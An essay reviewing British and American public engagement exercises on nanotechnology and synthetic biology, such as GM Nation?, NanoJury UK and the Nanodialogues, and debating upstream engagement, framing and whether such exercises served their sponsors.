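# Public Engagement on Nanotechnology and Synthetic Biology: Lessons for Deliberation on AI Risk

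## What nanotechnology and synthetic biology engagement was, and why it began

From about 2004, public bodies and universities in Britain and the United States recruited small groups of ordinary people, told them about a technology most of them knew little about, and asked what should happen next. The subject was usually nanotechnology and later also synthetic biology, and few products of either were on sale. The sponsors included research councils (the public bodies that fund university science in Britain), government departments, university centres and, once, the campaign group Greenpeace. Officials and social scientists called this public engagement, or upstream engagement when it came early in research, before applications and opposing camps had become fixed. Most of the groups were mini-publics, meaning that their members were chosen to resemble a wider population and met to learn about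 an issue and discuss it.

### The two technologies

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and below about 100 nanometres a material's chemical and electrical properties can change, as Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007) explain in *Moving engagement "upstream"*. Most of the scientific interest comes from the possibility that a familiar substance may do something new at this scale. The same possibility raises the most sober worry, because nobody can assume that a substance known to be harmless in bulk is also harmless as a fine dust in the lungs.

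Researchers expected nanotechnology to produce new materials, medicines and computers over the following 10 to 50 years, and enthusiasts talked of curing cancer. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, had written popular books about machines built molecule by molecule that could copy themselves. The most extreme fear, known as "grey goo", was that such machines would escape and keep copying themselves until they had consumed the living world. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, published a warning along these lines in 2000, and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* features a runaway swarm. In 2003 the Prince of Wales voiced concern, and nanotechnology became a public issue in Britain. A nanoscientist on the official British inquiry told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that Drexler's picture was "purely science fiction".

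Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, or the redesign of existing ones. Older genetic engineering mostly moved single genes between species, whereas synthetic biologists wanted to write DNA to order and assemble working systems from standard parts. In 2010 the American biologist Craig Venter announced a bacterium running on a genome made chemically in a laboratory. Supporters hoped for microbes that produce drugs and fuels. Critics feared that engineered organisms would escape or that someone would deliberately build a pathogen, or objected to people making life at all.

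Synthetic biology had no Drexler and no *Prey*, as the science-communication scholar Brigitte Nerlich remarked in Making Science Public's *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, and the public hardly discussed it. In an August 2008 survey of 1,003 American adults for the Wilson Center's *Poll* (2008), nearly nine in ten had heard little or nothing about it. Nerlich adds that the public outcry academics had expected over nanotechnology never came. So participants in workshops on these subjects mostly formed their opinions there, largely from what the organisers gave them.

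### Why British institutions turned to engagement

British officials were nervous about nanotechnology largely because of earlier trouble over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") and genetically modified (GM) crops. BSE is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Ministers spent years assuring the public that British beef was safe, but in March 1996 they had to announce that the disease had probably passed to people. The dispute over GM crops followed within a couple of years. In the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The BSE Inquiry* (2001), Lord Phillips, who led the inquiry, listed open communication with the public among its lessons, alongside better surveillance of animal disease.

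In 2000, a House of Lords committee reported on science and society, diagnosing a "crisis of trust" and calling for "a new mood for dialogue" (Research Professional News, *Twenty years after influential Lords report*). Lord Jenkin's account of the background to that inquiry, given at a meeting of the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000), included BSE, GM crops and Brent Spar, the disused oil installation that Shell tried to sink in the Atlantic in 1995 until a Greenpeace campaign stopped it.

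Since the Royal Society's Bodmer report of 1985, the usual response to public doubt had been to explain more science. Dialogue departed from this approach. Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, and colleagues had criticised the assumption behind it, which they called the deficit model. It holds that people distrust a technology because they lack facts about it, and will trust it once they have them. The physicist Richard Jones, who advised the research councils, sets out their objections in Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*. The model was patronising because it ignored the expertise of people without science degrees, and misleading because people may be worried about the institutions that will run the technology and not about technical matters at all. BSE illustrates the second objection, since someone who understood cattle diseases perfectly would still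 have had good reason to doubt the ministry. In the United States, Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, also saw little evidence that more science education had helped.

The government's big experiment in dialogue was GM Nation?, a national debate on GM crops in the summer of 2003. According to the Open University, it involved between 400 and 700 meetings and produced about 37,000 feedback forms. The organisers also recruited ten "narrow-but-deep" groups, which each met twice and excluded people who knew much about the controversy or were involved in it. The debate revealed widespread mistrust of the government and the multinational companies involved, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*.

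Independent evaluators then compared the result with a survey by the polling firm MORI, which interviewed 1,363 people in their homes just after the debate closed. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) says that 36 per cent opposed GM food, fewer than the debate had suggested. Yet 85 per cent thought too little was known about long-term effects on health, while 56 per cent agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. The gap between the debate and the survey is probably due to who came to the meetings. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon note that many participants in the open events had firm positions before they arrived, and they also blame organisational, financial and political constraints.

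Some critics concluded that the debate had come too late. IIED, a development research institute, argued that consulting the public after a technology is on sale can create an illusion of consent, and it reported calls to move all such engagement "upstream", to an earlier stage of development. In 2003 the government, concerned that nanotechnology might follow the same course as GM food, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate it. Their 2004 report recommended a public debate before opinions became fixed.

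An official who fears another GM dispute may want to hear from the public early enough to change course, or may want to head off opposition to a course already chosen. The same official can have both motives, and much of the later argument over these exercises is about which one mattered more.

### The American route

In the United States, the encouragement came from the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which became law on 3 December 2003. The Act gave the federal nanotechnology programme a legal basis and authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. It also required the programme to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns received attention. Congress named two of these concerns: the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".

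The same list includes the provision on public input, under which the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office was to hold regular public discussions. These could include consensus conferences, citizens' panels and "educational events", but only "as appropriate". According to the blog Technopolis (2004), the House of Representatives' bill included citizens' panels, the Senate reportedly cut them, and the final Act restored some of the content.

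The provision obliged no one to do very much. The council in charge of the programme had to "take into consideration" the panels' recommendations, together with the views of universities, states and industry, but it did not have to reply. Congress fixed no number of panels, and its list of sums for the five agencies includes none for the panels. A museum evening would satisfy "educational events" as well as a consensus conference would. A policy link is an arrangement made beforehand by which a named body must consider or answer the results of a public engagement exercise, and this was a link of the weakest sort. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent*, saw in the Act an unresolved tension between the drive for rapid development and the pressure to deal with social concerns. The provision was still in force two decades later, in the text as amended to the end of 2022 (U.S. Congress,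 *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, 2023).

American motives were as mixed as British ones. Cobb mentions the rejection of GM food as a reason why government and industry accepted some public involvement. Priest and Greenhalgh (2011), in *Nanotechnology as an experiment in democracy*, thought the effort came from a wish both to improve democracy and to protect the technology from undue public interference. The prompt for synthetic biology came later, when a presidential bioethics commission made "democratic deliberation" one of five principles for governing emerging technologies in 2010 (Gusmano and Kaebnick 2014, *Exploring the Meaning of Democratic Deliberation over Synthetic Biology*). The commission meant deliberation among "all stakeholders", which need not involve a panel of lay people.

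### How each format works

Organisers use the names of these formats loosely, so some figures help to define them. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter for the OECD, Česnulaitytė calculated averages from 289 cases up to 2020. In every case, a public authority commissioned the process, and randomly selected participants met face to face for at least a day. Several of the nanotechnology exercises would not meet one of these criteria, so her averages describe the most official versions of the formats.

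A citizens' jury has roughly 12 to 25 members, who hear and question witnesses, debate among themselves and reach recommendations, often by vote. Ned Crosby devised it in the United States in 1971, and the original version runs for three to six days in a row. *The NanoJury in the United Kingdom* contrasts juries with methods that seek consensus, since jurors do not need to agree. Juries were popular with British public bodies around 2000, but Česnulaitytė reports that these juries had a poor reputation for design and impact.

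The consensus conference is a Danish model in which roughly 10 to 15 lay people receive background reading, question experts with a facilitator's help, and write a report that all of them can accept. Česnulaitytė reports an average of four days of meetings over two weeks. In Denmark, the parliament's Board of Technology takes the report to parliament and distributes it to the press and the public, so the panel knows where its work is going. The need for agreement forces people to deal with objections, but it also puts pressure on whoever is in the minority.

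A deliberative poll measures how opinion changes, without asking participants to reach a verdict. The organisers survey a random sample, give it balanced briefing material, split it into moderated small groups, let the groups question competing experts, and then survey everyone again in confidence. Ideally, a control group that does not deliberate answers the same questions, so that the organisers can separate the effect of discussion from the effect of news events. The average poll has 226 people and lasts 1.6 days. The method's inventor, the political scientist James Fishkin, argues in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling* that a jury of 25 is too small for anyone to test whether it represents the public or whether its changes of mind are more than noise. However, a jury gets more than twice as many days and can put its conclusions in its own words.

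A citizens' assembly is a larger mini-public, usually of 40 people or more, that meets over several days and makes recommendations. The first met in British Columbia in 2004 to consider electoral reform. On average, an assembly has 90 members and meets for almost 19 days over 47 weeks. Members learn about the issue, take outside submissions, deliberate and vote. Often they also publish a minority report, and the government responds.

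Public dialogue is the UK term for commissioned workshops in which lay people discuss a technology with scientists and officials. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) commissioned a typical dialogue on nanotechnology in healthcare. A contractor ran two workshops in each of London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea, with 22 lay people at each. A steering committee approved the written materials, and scientists, social scientists and council staff attended. The result is a contractor's report on what people favoured and what bothered them.

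For nanotechnology, organisers used the citizens' jury (NanoJury UK), the consensus conference (the US National Citizens' Technology Forum, which ran in six cities at once) and the public dialogue. For synthetic biology, the main exercise was a British public dialogue. Nobody appears to have held a deliberative poll, the format best suited to measuring changes of mind, on either technology. The nearest thing to one is a classroom exercise Fishkin describes, in which the physicist Saul Perlmutter's students at Berkeley, who were not a random sample, deliberated on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. None of the six citizens' assemblies in Česnulaitytė's count dealt with nanotechnology or synthetic biology. The evidence on how discussion affected people's views therefore comes from smaller and less random groups than a deliberative poll would have used.

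| Exercise | Dates |
|---|---|
| UK consensus conference on plant biotechnology | 1994 |
| GM Nation? | 2003 |
| Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering inquiry | 2003–2004 |
| NanoJury UK | April–September 2005 |
| Nanodialogues (UK) | 2006–2007 |
| US National Citizens' Technology Forum | March 2008 |
| EPSRC dialogue on nanotechnology in healthcare | Spring 2008 |
| UK Synthetic Biology Dialogue | 2009–2010 |

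### Two meanings of framing

Critics of these exercises often complain about framing, and the word covers two different things.

Message framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress. Researchers test its effect by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a text. Half of a sample might read about nanoparticles that carry a drug to a tumour, and the other half about nanoparticles that lodge in the lungs. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their attitudes can be attributed to the text.

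Organiser framing is the organisers' choice of question, witnesses and briefing material. The EPSRC workshops discussed six applications from an earlier consultation with academics, clinicians and industry. The American forum's organisers picked human enhancement as the topic and sent each panellist a 61-page background document. These choices need not be slanted, and Cobb describes the document as balanced and vetted by experts. But a group asked to compare six medical uses will spend most of its time doing that, whatever else its members might have raised. Cobb reports the same criticism in a footnote, that organisers determine who gets to deliberate and about what.

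Organiser framing is also harder to detect than message framing. An experiment on message framing has a comparison group built in. Organiser framing reaches everybody in the room, so a survey before and after the event cannot separate its effect from the effect of discussion. To detect it, somebody would have to run the same exercise at least twice, with a different question or different witnesses.

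## The case for asking the public early

The organisers of a public engagement exercise choose its timing as well as its question and witnesses, and the British advocates of upstream engagement thought that earlier organisers had mostly chosen the timing badly. *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet published by the think tank Demos, is their best-known statement. It argued that scientists and officials had learned to consult people about new technologies, but usually only about risks, and often too late to change much.

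### The argument for going upstream

The argument starts from the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies have built plants, customers have formed habits, and changing course is expensive. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon present upstream engagement as a response to this dilemma. The theory was that people with varied points of view, brought in early, would identify the parts of a technology that might be hard to control later.

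Wilsdon and Willis use electricity to show the problem with starting late. In the 1880s, they write, Thomas Edison was experimenting with small generating plants in homes and offices around New York. He lost a fight for investment to Nikola Tesla, and the alternating-current grid became the backbone of the American system. A government that wanted to go back to small local generators would now have to change planning rules, land use and building design as well as the machinery. In 2004, they thought nanotechnology was roughly where biotechnology had been around 1980, with its forms and uses still open.

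Not every technology becomes hard to change in this way. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon argue that entrenchment, long lead times and large scale make a technology difficult to control, and they expected many nanotechnologies to have none of these properties. A shop can withdraw a sun cream containing nanoparticles far more easily than a country can replace its grid. The case for early steering is therefore stronger for some uses of nanotechnology than for others, but in 2004 nobody could say which uses those were.

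The other half of the argument is that lay people would raise questions that risk assessment leaves out. A risk assessor estimates how likely a product is to cause certain harms, but doesn't consider whether anyone needs it, who will own it, or who will answer for unforeseen effects. Wilsdon and Willis cite researchers at Lancaster University who compared public attitudes to GM crops and to information technology. They found that policy-makers tended to ask what the risks were. Members of the public also asked what unforeseen effects there might be, who would take charge of them, and whether those people could be trusted.

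The pamphlet's strongest example is a US National Science Foundation study of what might follow from merging nanotechnology with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. The study listed "brain-to-brain interaction" among the possible benefits. A safety assessor could examine such a device thoroughly without anybody asking whether it was worth having. Wilsdon and Willis asked who had chosen these goals, and why, when more than a billion people lacked safe water.

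If questions like these can redirect a technology only while several directions remain open, people have to raise them early. But Wilsdon and Willis did not think raising them early was enough, because others had already tried it. In 1973 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique behind genetic engineering. The committee acted early and cautiously, calling for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments, but its members were eleven male scientists, all active in the field. At the British consensus conference on plant biotechnology in 1994, lay people questioned experts over three days before an audience of more than 300, but no minister or research council was obliged to use their report. One commentator quoted in the pamphlet called it an admirable initiative "in a political cul-de-sac". Wilsdon and Willis wanted lay people to discuss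 purposes as well as risks, and they wanted the results to reach whoever was making the decisions.

### What the 2004 inquiry recommended

*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, published by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering on 29 July 2004, gave these ideas official standing. The 15-member working group included a philosopher, a consumer advocate, an environmentalist and a social scientist. It judged that most nanotechnology was still upstream, in that funders had yet to make many of the big investment decisions, the more radical effects were hypothetical, and the public had hardly heard of it. Its 21 recommendations included an adequately funded public dialogue, ethical training for research students and staff, and a standing group to look out for problems in new technologies generally.

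Ministers accepted the call for dialogue. Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, said that debate on major technologies should take place "upstream", although Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon noted that the word did not appear in the government's formal response. Wilsdon and Willis praised the working group but thought it had still put risk first. Its members expected the public to ask who would control nanotechnologies and who would benefit, but did little with those questions beyond calling for more research.

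Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed 24 people about the inquiry between August 2004 and January 2005, and found broad support for it, including among people who had expected a whitewash. Pidgeon was the working group's social scientist, so this is partly an insider's assessment. Their paper defines upstream engagement in the usual way, as dialogue and deliberation among affected parties about a potentially controversial technology, early in research and development and "in advance of significant applications or social controversy". *Opening up nanotechnology dialogue with the publics* (Pidgeon and Rogers-Hayden, 2007) gives a stricter definition, under which participation comes before any significant research and development. Nanotechnology in 2004 had few applications and little controversy, so it meets the first definition. It is doubtful that it meets the second, because the US Congress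 had already authorised billions of dollars for research.

### Three reasons that pull apart

Supporters of early engagement had different reasons for wanting it. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon sort these reasons using a scheme that the American policy scholar Daniel Fiorino published in 1990. The normative reason is that people have a democratic right to a say in decisions that affect them, whether or not their input improves those decisions. The substantive reason is that public input improves decisions, because lay people notice things that specialists miss. The instrumental reason is that consultation makes a decision look legitimate and so wins trust and acceptance.

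Suppose an environmental regulator is deciding whether to let companies clean polluted ground by injecting nanoparticles into it. If the regulator believes that people have a right to be heard, it has to choose participants at random or let anyone take part, leave residents near the sites free to reject the whole scheme, and respond to them.

A regulator that mainly wants a better decision may need only a dozen people, as long as they know things the scientists don't and meet before the scientists have settled what to measure. The US National Research Council made a similar argument in 1996. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon conclude from it that a concern nobody raises when the problem is first framed may be missing from all the later analysis, and that this can invalidate the analysis. For this purpose, participants should be able to redefine the question and call their own witnesses. Wilsdon and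 Willis thought a citizens' jury allowed this better than most formats.

If the regulator's aim is acceptance, it needs many participants and publicity, because a meeting of a dozen people won't reassure residents who never heard of it. The regulator also has a motive to keep the question of whether to proceed at all off the agenda. Trust might rise after such an exercise even if it changed nothing, so a sponsor who measures trust could count it as a success when it had failed by the standards of the other two reasons for asking the public.

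Sponsors rarely chose between these aims. Wilsdon and Willis concluded that the government had held GM Nation? partly because it was the right thing to do and certainly because ministers wanted to be seen doing it. They doubted that better decisions had been a motive, since ministers never explained how they would use the results. The government's ten-year science strategy of 2004 called for upstream debate so that technologies would not later be "held back by public scepticism". A nanoscientist on the Royal Society's working group told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that "all new technologies need public acceptance otherwise they just won't take off". These instrumental reasons are hard to reconcile with the hope expressed in the pamphlet that the public would alter the research agenda. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon could not see how organisers would use the same exercise to open research to scrutiny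 and to shape public opinion in its favour.

### What people can judge early on

Even if a sponsor's motives are good, the argument for early discussion has a gap. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to control early on, when nobody yet knows what it will do. Advocates emphasize the chance for control, but lay people know no more about the future than scientists do. The best reply is that people can discuss purpose, ownership and trust before the effects are known. For example, they can ask who will hold the patents on a nanomaterial before anyone has found out what its particles do in a lung. How well this reply works depends on what happens when real groups try such discussions.

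The advocates of early engagement had doubts themselves. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon asked what people could discuss when there were so few products and examples, and whether Drexler's self-copying machines were worth discussing at all. They also worried that the choice of method could determine the result, a problem the Royal Society's inquiry had already met. Its survey found fairly positive views among people who could define nanotechnology, while its two workshops found enthusiasm mixed with worry about long-term risks and control. Richard Jones, writing on Soft Machines, adds that the further the science is from any use, the harder it is to explain and the more the experts disagree about where it will lead. When Demos followed up its 2004 pamphlet with *The Public Value of Science*, Jones found it much less certain in tone (Soft Machines' *Uncertainties about public engagement*).

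One experiment gives some idea of how people judge a technology they know little about. Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues (2009), in *Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications*, ran four half-day workshops at the same time in Santa Barbara, California, and Cardiff, Wales. Participants discussed uses of nanotechnology in energy and in health, including human enhancement. In both countries they talked more about benefits than risks and thought highly of science, although BSE and the GM dispute might have been expected to make the British warier. Their views depended much more on the application than on the country, and they viewed energy uses substantially more favourably than health and enhancement uses.

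*People in the U.S. and the U.K. Show Strong Similarities* (Gallessich 2008), a university release, gives an explanation from Barbara Herr Harthorn, who led the research team. She said that people who felt new energy technologies were urgently needed saw high benefits and lower risks, whatever the materials or environmental hazards involved. Health raised moral dilemmas for them, but energy did not. Some British participants did bring up GM, BSE and foot-and-mouth disease, and people in both countries doubted whether governments, industry and scientists could be fully trusted to control the technology.

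Four half-day meetings in two cities cannot establish what Americans or Britons think, and they could easily have missed a modest national difference. The gap in opinion between energy and health uses is more convincing because it appeared in both countries. It supports advocates of early engagement on one point, because people were weighing what the technology was for, which a risk assessment would have left out. But if opinion depends this much on the use, a general discussion of "nanotechnology" mostly reflects the examples the organisers brought. People who like a solar cell because the world needs energy also have not really formed a view about the particles in it.

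In the Nanodialogues, Demos tried to avoid the vagueness by taking one concrete setting at a time. The government's Office of Science and Innovation funded the four exercises, which the organisers described as experiments. *Responsible nanotechnology R&I*, from the EU-funded public involvement project NANO2ALL, lists the partners and places.

| Dates | Place | Partner | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
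| January–February 2006 | London | Environment Agency | Using nanoparticles to clean up contaminated ground |
| May–June 2006 | Swindon | Two research councils | Public influence on research agendas, especially where nanotechnology meets biotechnology |
| July 2006 | Near Harare, Zimbabwe | Practical Action, a campaign group | Whether nanotechnology could help poor communities, particularly to get clean water |
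| December 2006–January 2007 | Port Sunlight, Newcastle and London | Unilever | Public engagement in a company's research |

The London exercise, which the organisers called a people's inquiry, is the best documented. Thirteen residents of east London, among them two nurses, two teachers and a web developer, met three times for five hours. The organisers paid them and did not tell them the subject beforehand. Twelve professionals from the Environment Agency, universities, Greenpeace and the campaign group Corporate Watch answered their questions. The residents had to consider whether the clean-up method was safe enough to authorise, and they unanimously agreed on 12 recommendations.

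The follow-up was better than usual. Four of the residents met officials from the environment ministry in May 2006, and the ministry replied to the panel in writing that September. The government's rules on the technique mostly matched the panel's advice, but that advice largely matched what the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had already recommended, so there is no way to tell how much the residents contributed.

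Independent evaluators from the University of Liverpool thought well of the inquiry, with two reservations that bear on timing. Some residents would have liked a say in choosing the experts, who came mostly from research and made the discussion heavy on science. The evaluators also pointed out that the subject was not upstream, since clean-up with nanoparticles was already well developed and Americans had run trials. The residents had something definite to judge because other people had already made most of the early choices. Even so, their discussion drifted towards the place of nanotechnology in society, and they framed their recommendations in those terms too. This is good evidence that lay people ask about more than risk, and it suggests that a concrete case may be a better way into the larger questions than an abstract introduction.

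The DEEPEN project, which the European Commission funded from 2006 to 2009, took the opposite approach and studied how people imagine a technology they barely know. *Reconfiguring Responsibility* (Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues, 2009) describes the project's six discussion groups in Britain and four in Portugal. Researchers recruited people with something in common, such as members of a church or a patients' organisation, environmental activists, or confident supporters of technology. Each group met for an evening and then for a Saturday workshop, where they devised and performed a scene about a nanotechnological future.

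The researchers found the same five stories in both countries. In the first, people get what they wanted and it brings disaster. In the second, someone meddles with something best left alone and lets out evils, as Pandora did when she opened her box. In the third, scientists tamper with natural boundaries, such as the one between living and non-living things. In the fourth, ordinary people feel powerless over a technology that is coming anyway. In the fifth, the benefits go to those who already have money and power, while everyone else stays where they were. Davies and colleagues concluded that lay people reject the idea that technical progress reliably brings social progress. Few were simply for or against nanotechnology, and participants tended to see its good and bad sides as inseparable.

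This does not fit easily with the optimism in Santa Barbara and Cardiff. The methods probably explain much of the difference. The DEEPEN groups built their performances around what they felt was the most pressing concern for the future, and a group that starts from a concern will probably tell a worried story. The number of stories is also debatable. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a philosopher on the project, thought that the first three were one very old story about desire, evil and the sacred, and that the other two formed a modern one about power and exploitation.

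The stories were not specific to nanotechnology. Davies and colleagues observe that much of what worried people had also been a concern with earlier technologies. An official can therefore learn a good deal about public values before any product exists, but worries that apply to nearly every technology will not help the official choose between two research programmes. Davies and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and urged organisers to replace open-ended conversation about remote futures with deliberation on current research and present decisions, such as the use of antibacterial silver nanoparticles in consumer goods. The 2008 British dialogue on nanomedicine, which compared six named uses before a funding decision, is close to what they recommended.

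### Engagement that follows the technology

To solve the timing problem, advocates propose engaging the public repeatedly instead of looking for a single right moment. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon call for "an ongoing cycle" of dialogue and criticise the image of a stream for implying that technology flows in one direction from laboratory to shop. Wilsdon and Willis say that people's opinions and the technology can develop together. Davies and colleagues want linked events rather than one-off meetings.

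Human embryo research in Britain offers a precedent for early public engagement. Public discussion began with the Warnock Committee in the 1980s and continued through the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and the Human Genetics Commission. Wilsdon and Willis report a widespread feeling that this worked where the handling of GM crops failed, and they attribute that partly to deliberation that started early and kept pace with the science. One example cannot prove that early engagement works, and embryo research takes place in a small number of clinics and laboratories, which a single regulator can supervise, while nanotechnology is used in products ranging from paint to medicine.

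If people need to be asked again once the uses are clearer, their first answers were provisional, and a sponsor who quotes them years later as public consent is misusing them. Anyone who makes this reply also has to give up the hope that early talk would prevent a fight. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon warn that it might even divide people more, because visions of a future society can be harder to reconcile than opinions about a product. Asking again also costs more, since the main advances in nanotechnology might be decades away and the Nanodialogues lasted only thirteen months.

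Repeating the engagement does not remove the original difficulty. At each later round people know more and can judge better, but companies and funders have also invested more and have less room to change. Later rounds can alter the outcome only if the sponsor commits near the start to keeping some decisions open until the public has discussed them, even though that is when it knows least about what those decisions will be.

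## The case that the exercises served their sponsors

Jasber Singh was a researcher on NanoJury UK, the citizens' jury that discussed nanotechnology in Halifax, West Yorkshire, in 2005. Afterwards, Singh doubted that sponsors would hold decisions open for the public. In *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement*, Singh concluded that it makes no difference how far upstream the public goes if the stream is "polluted", meaning that research neglects people's needs and does little for justice.

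Critics argue that the sponsor of an exercise chooses the technology, and the organisers then choose the question and the witnesses. The participants advise a body that has no duty to act on their advice, or even to respond. The sponsor can still point to the event afterwards as a sign that it asked the public and the public more or less agreed. In their view, this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

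The suspicion that public engagement serves its sponsors is older than nanotechnology. Singh cites the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, who reported in 1975 that much of what passed for participation was an attempt by powerful people to co-opt the public. Singh also noticed a British university advertising for a public engagement officer to "undertake public relations on behalf of stem-cell researchers".

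Brian Wynne, the critic of the deficit model, drew a distinction that other critics often use between invited and uninvited participation. When an institution invites people to participate, it chooses the occasion and the participants and defines the issue. Uninvited participants, such as Greenpeace in its campaign over Brent Spar, organise themselves, often because they reject the official definition of the issue. Wynne's complaint is that invitations carry the institution's idea of what is at stake, usually without anyone noticing. For example, a panel that agrees to discuss how to manage the risks of nanoparticles has accepted, at least for the day, that the issue is risk.

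Davies, Kearnes and Macnaghten (2010), in *Nanotechnology and Public Engagement*, take up another of Wynne's points, that officials who stopped seeing the public as lacking knowledge could easily start seeing it as lacking trust, and engagement then became the way to increase that trust. They cite a 2008 government document whose first aim for science and society was "a society excited by and valuing science". By that standard, a workshop that left people less excited about science would be a failure, even if they had good reasons.

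The government was fairly open about its own interest in dialogue. *Democratic technologies* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007), the final report of a group that followed six British nanotechnology projects, quotes the government's reply to the 2004 Royal Society inquiry, which described dialogue as "crucial in securing a future for nanotechnologies". Richard Jones pointed out in *Nanotechnology uncertainties and (missed) opportunities*, on Soft Machines, that the government's new dialogue fund, Sciencewise, would pay only if organisers raised matching money elsewhere, which could make the results look less independent.

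### How NanoJury UK worked

Both sides cite NanoJury UK. Doug Parr of Greenpeace UK and Mark Welland, a materials scientist at Cambridge University's Nanoscience Centre, came up with the idea. The *Guardian* joined as media partner, and PEALS, a research centre at Newcastle University, ran the sessions. Greenpeace, PEALS, Cambridge's nanotechnology collaboration and a European research network shared the cash cost, which had reached £45,000 by June 2005. PEALS staff also did a lot of unpaid work.

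Greenpeace, like any ministry, had its own purposes. In *NanoJury UK*, Parr says he started the jury partly because talk of risk had overshadowed the wider issues in the GM debate, and partly because campaigners needed to influence technologies before money and political support were committed to them. He thought that a public process with credible sponsors would achieve more than "endless Greenpeace policy papers".

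Accounts of the jury's size and length differ. Singh reports 25 recruits and 12 weeks, split equally between two topics. Gavelin and colleagues report 16 jurors and 18 sessions of two and a half hours. James Wilsdon, in openDemocracy's *Small talk*, reports 20 people and five months. Most likely, 25 people signed up and some dropped out, and Wilsdon's five months run from the first meeting in April to the launch of the findings in September. Gavelin and colleagues date the jury to June and July, which was probably the nanotechnology half. By their figures, the jurors met for about 45 hours, with 25 of those hours on nanotechnology.

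The organisers chose the jurors only partly at random, although Wilsdon says the selection was random. They wrote to people on the electoral register and also took suggestions from youth and community workers, because they wanted people whom policy-makers seldom hear from.

The two halves of the jury worked differently.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Young people, exclusion and crime | Nanotechnology |
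| Who chose the subject | The jurors | The funders and organisers |
| Who found the witnesses | The facilitators and jurors together | A panel overseeing the project |
| Witnesses | Youth and community workers, drug rehabilitation workers, senior police officers | Six speakers, some for, some against and some undecided |
| Sessions | 8 | 10 |

Each witness spoke for up to 15 minutes, took requests for clarification and left the room. The jurors worked out their questions in small groups with a facilitator, and the witness came back to answer them. One witness, Jim Thomas, argued for a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles, which his campaign organisation, the ETC Group, wanted.

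Singh thought the jurors were active partners in the first half but had little more than a passive role in the second. Researchers can rarely watch the same people under both arrangements, but this comparison is imperfect because the subject also changed. Halifax residents knew from experience whom to ask about drugs and policing, whereas few could have named a toxicologist who worked on nanoparticles, so they would probably have been more passive on nanotechnology under any organiser. The organisers could have reduced the difference by letting the jurors call their own witnesses after hearing the first few.

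Singh also complained that scientists and officials came to hear what the jurors thought of nanotechnology and mostly ignored what they said about crime, schools and drugs. Singh wanted those concerns to help set the research agenda, and proposed a "community co-inquiry", in which people start from what matters to them, specialists join as equals, and the group continues for as long as its members want.

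However, when the Halifax jurors had a free choice of topic, they picked young people and crime. It seems unlikely that any community group in 2005 would have picked nanoparticles. Under Singh's model, then, most people would have had no say on nanoparticles until the products were on sale, which was what had gone wrong with GM crops. For the public to discuss a technology early, somebody will have to invite them.

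### What the jurors recommended

The jurors made twenty recommendations. Six had everyone's support:

- A committee of lay people and a wide range of organisations should decide at which stages of publicly funded research to hold further juries. Where private money pays, a jury should look at the ethics and the social and environmental effects at the outset.
- The government should be more open about where it spends public money on nanotechnology.
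- It should support nanotechnologies that bring jobs to Britain, by investing in education, training and research.
- Public money should go to technologies that help with long-term problems such as health and the environment, with incentives and conditions for private firms.
- All manufactured nanoparticles should carry plain English labels and go through safety tests as if they were new substances, with controlled tests before any release into the environment.
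- Scientists should communicate better, and should go into schools.

Other recommendations went well beyond science policy. One was that the National Health Service should offer any safe and effective nano-medicine without discrimination. Another was that nanotechnologies would only be good if they gave people more leisure and family time.

Four jurors presented the findings in London on 21 September 2005. Many people who had watched the jury praised it highly, according to the *Report on the Presentation of the Provisional Recommendations of NanoJury UK* (2005). The jurors said that learning more about nanotechnology had not made them more negative about it. When a reporter asked for their general impression, all four were very positive about nanotechnology as long as somebody could assure its safety, Jones writes in Soft Machines' *Nanojury UK*. One liked the fact that smaller things are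 easier to carry, an industry observer wrote in *The Verdict*.

Each interested party saw its own position in the recommendations. Adrian Butt, who chaired the Nanotechnology Issues Dialogue Group, which coordinated policy across government departments, saw them as close to an endorsement of what the government was already doing. An executive of the nanotechnology company Oxonica was comfortable with their balanced tone. Foresight Institute's *Nanojury UK verdict overall positive* includes a statement from Parr welcoming the emphasis on health, the environment and renewable energy, although he had sounded slightly disappointed at the launch. Two months later he read the recommendations as a case against a "dash for cash".

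The recommendations were general enough to support all these readings. A minister can accurately quote the one about jobs, and Greenpeace can do the same with the one about attaching conditions to public money. Parr conceded that one might call them "a mixture of the obvious and the implausible".

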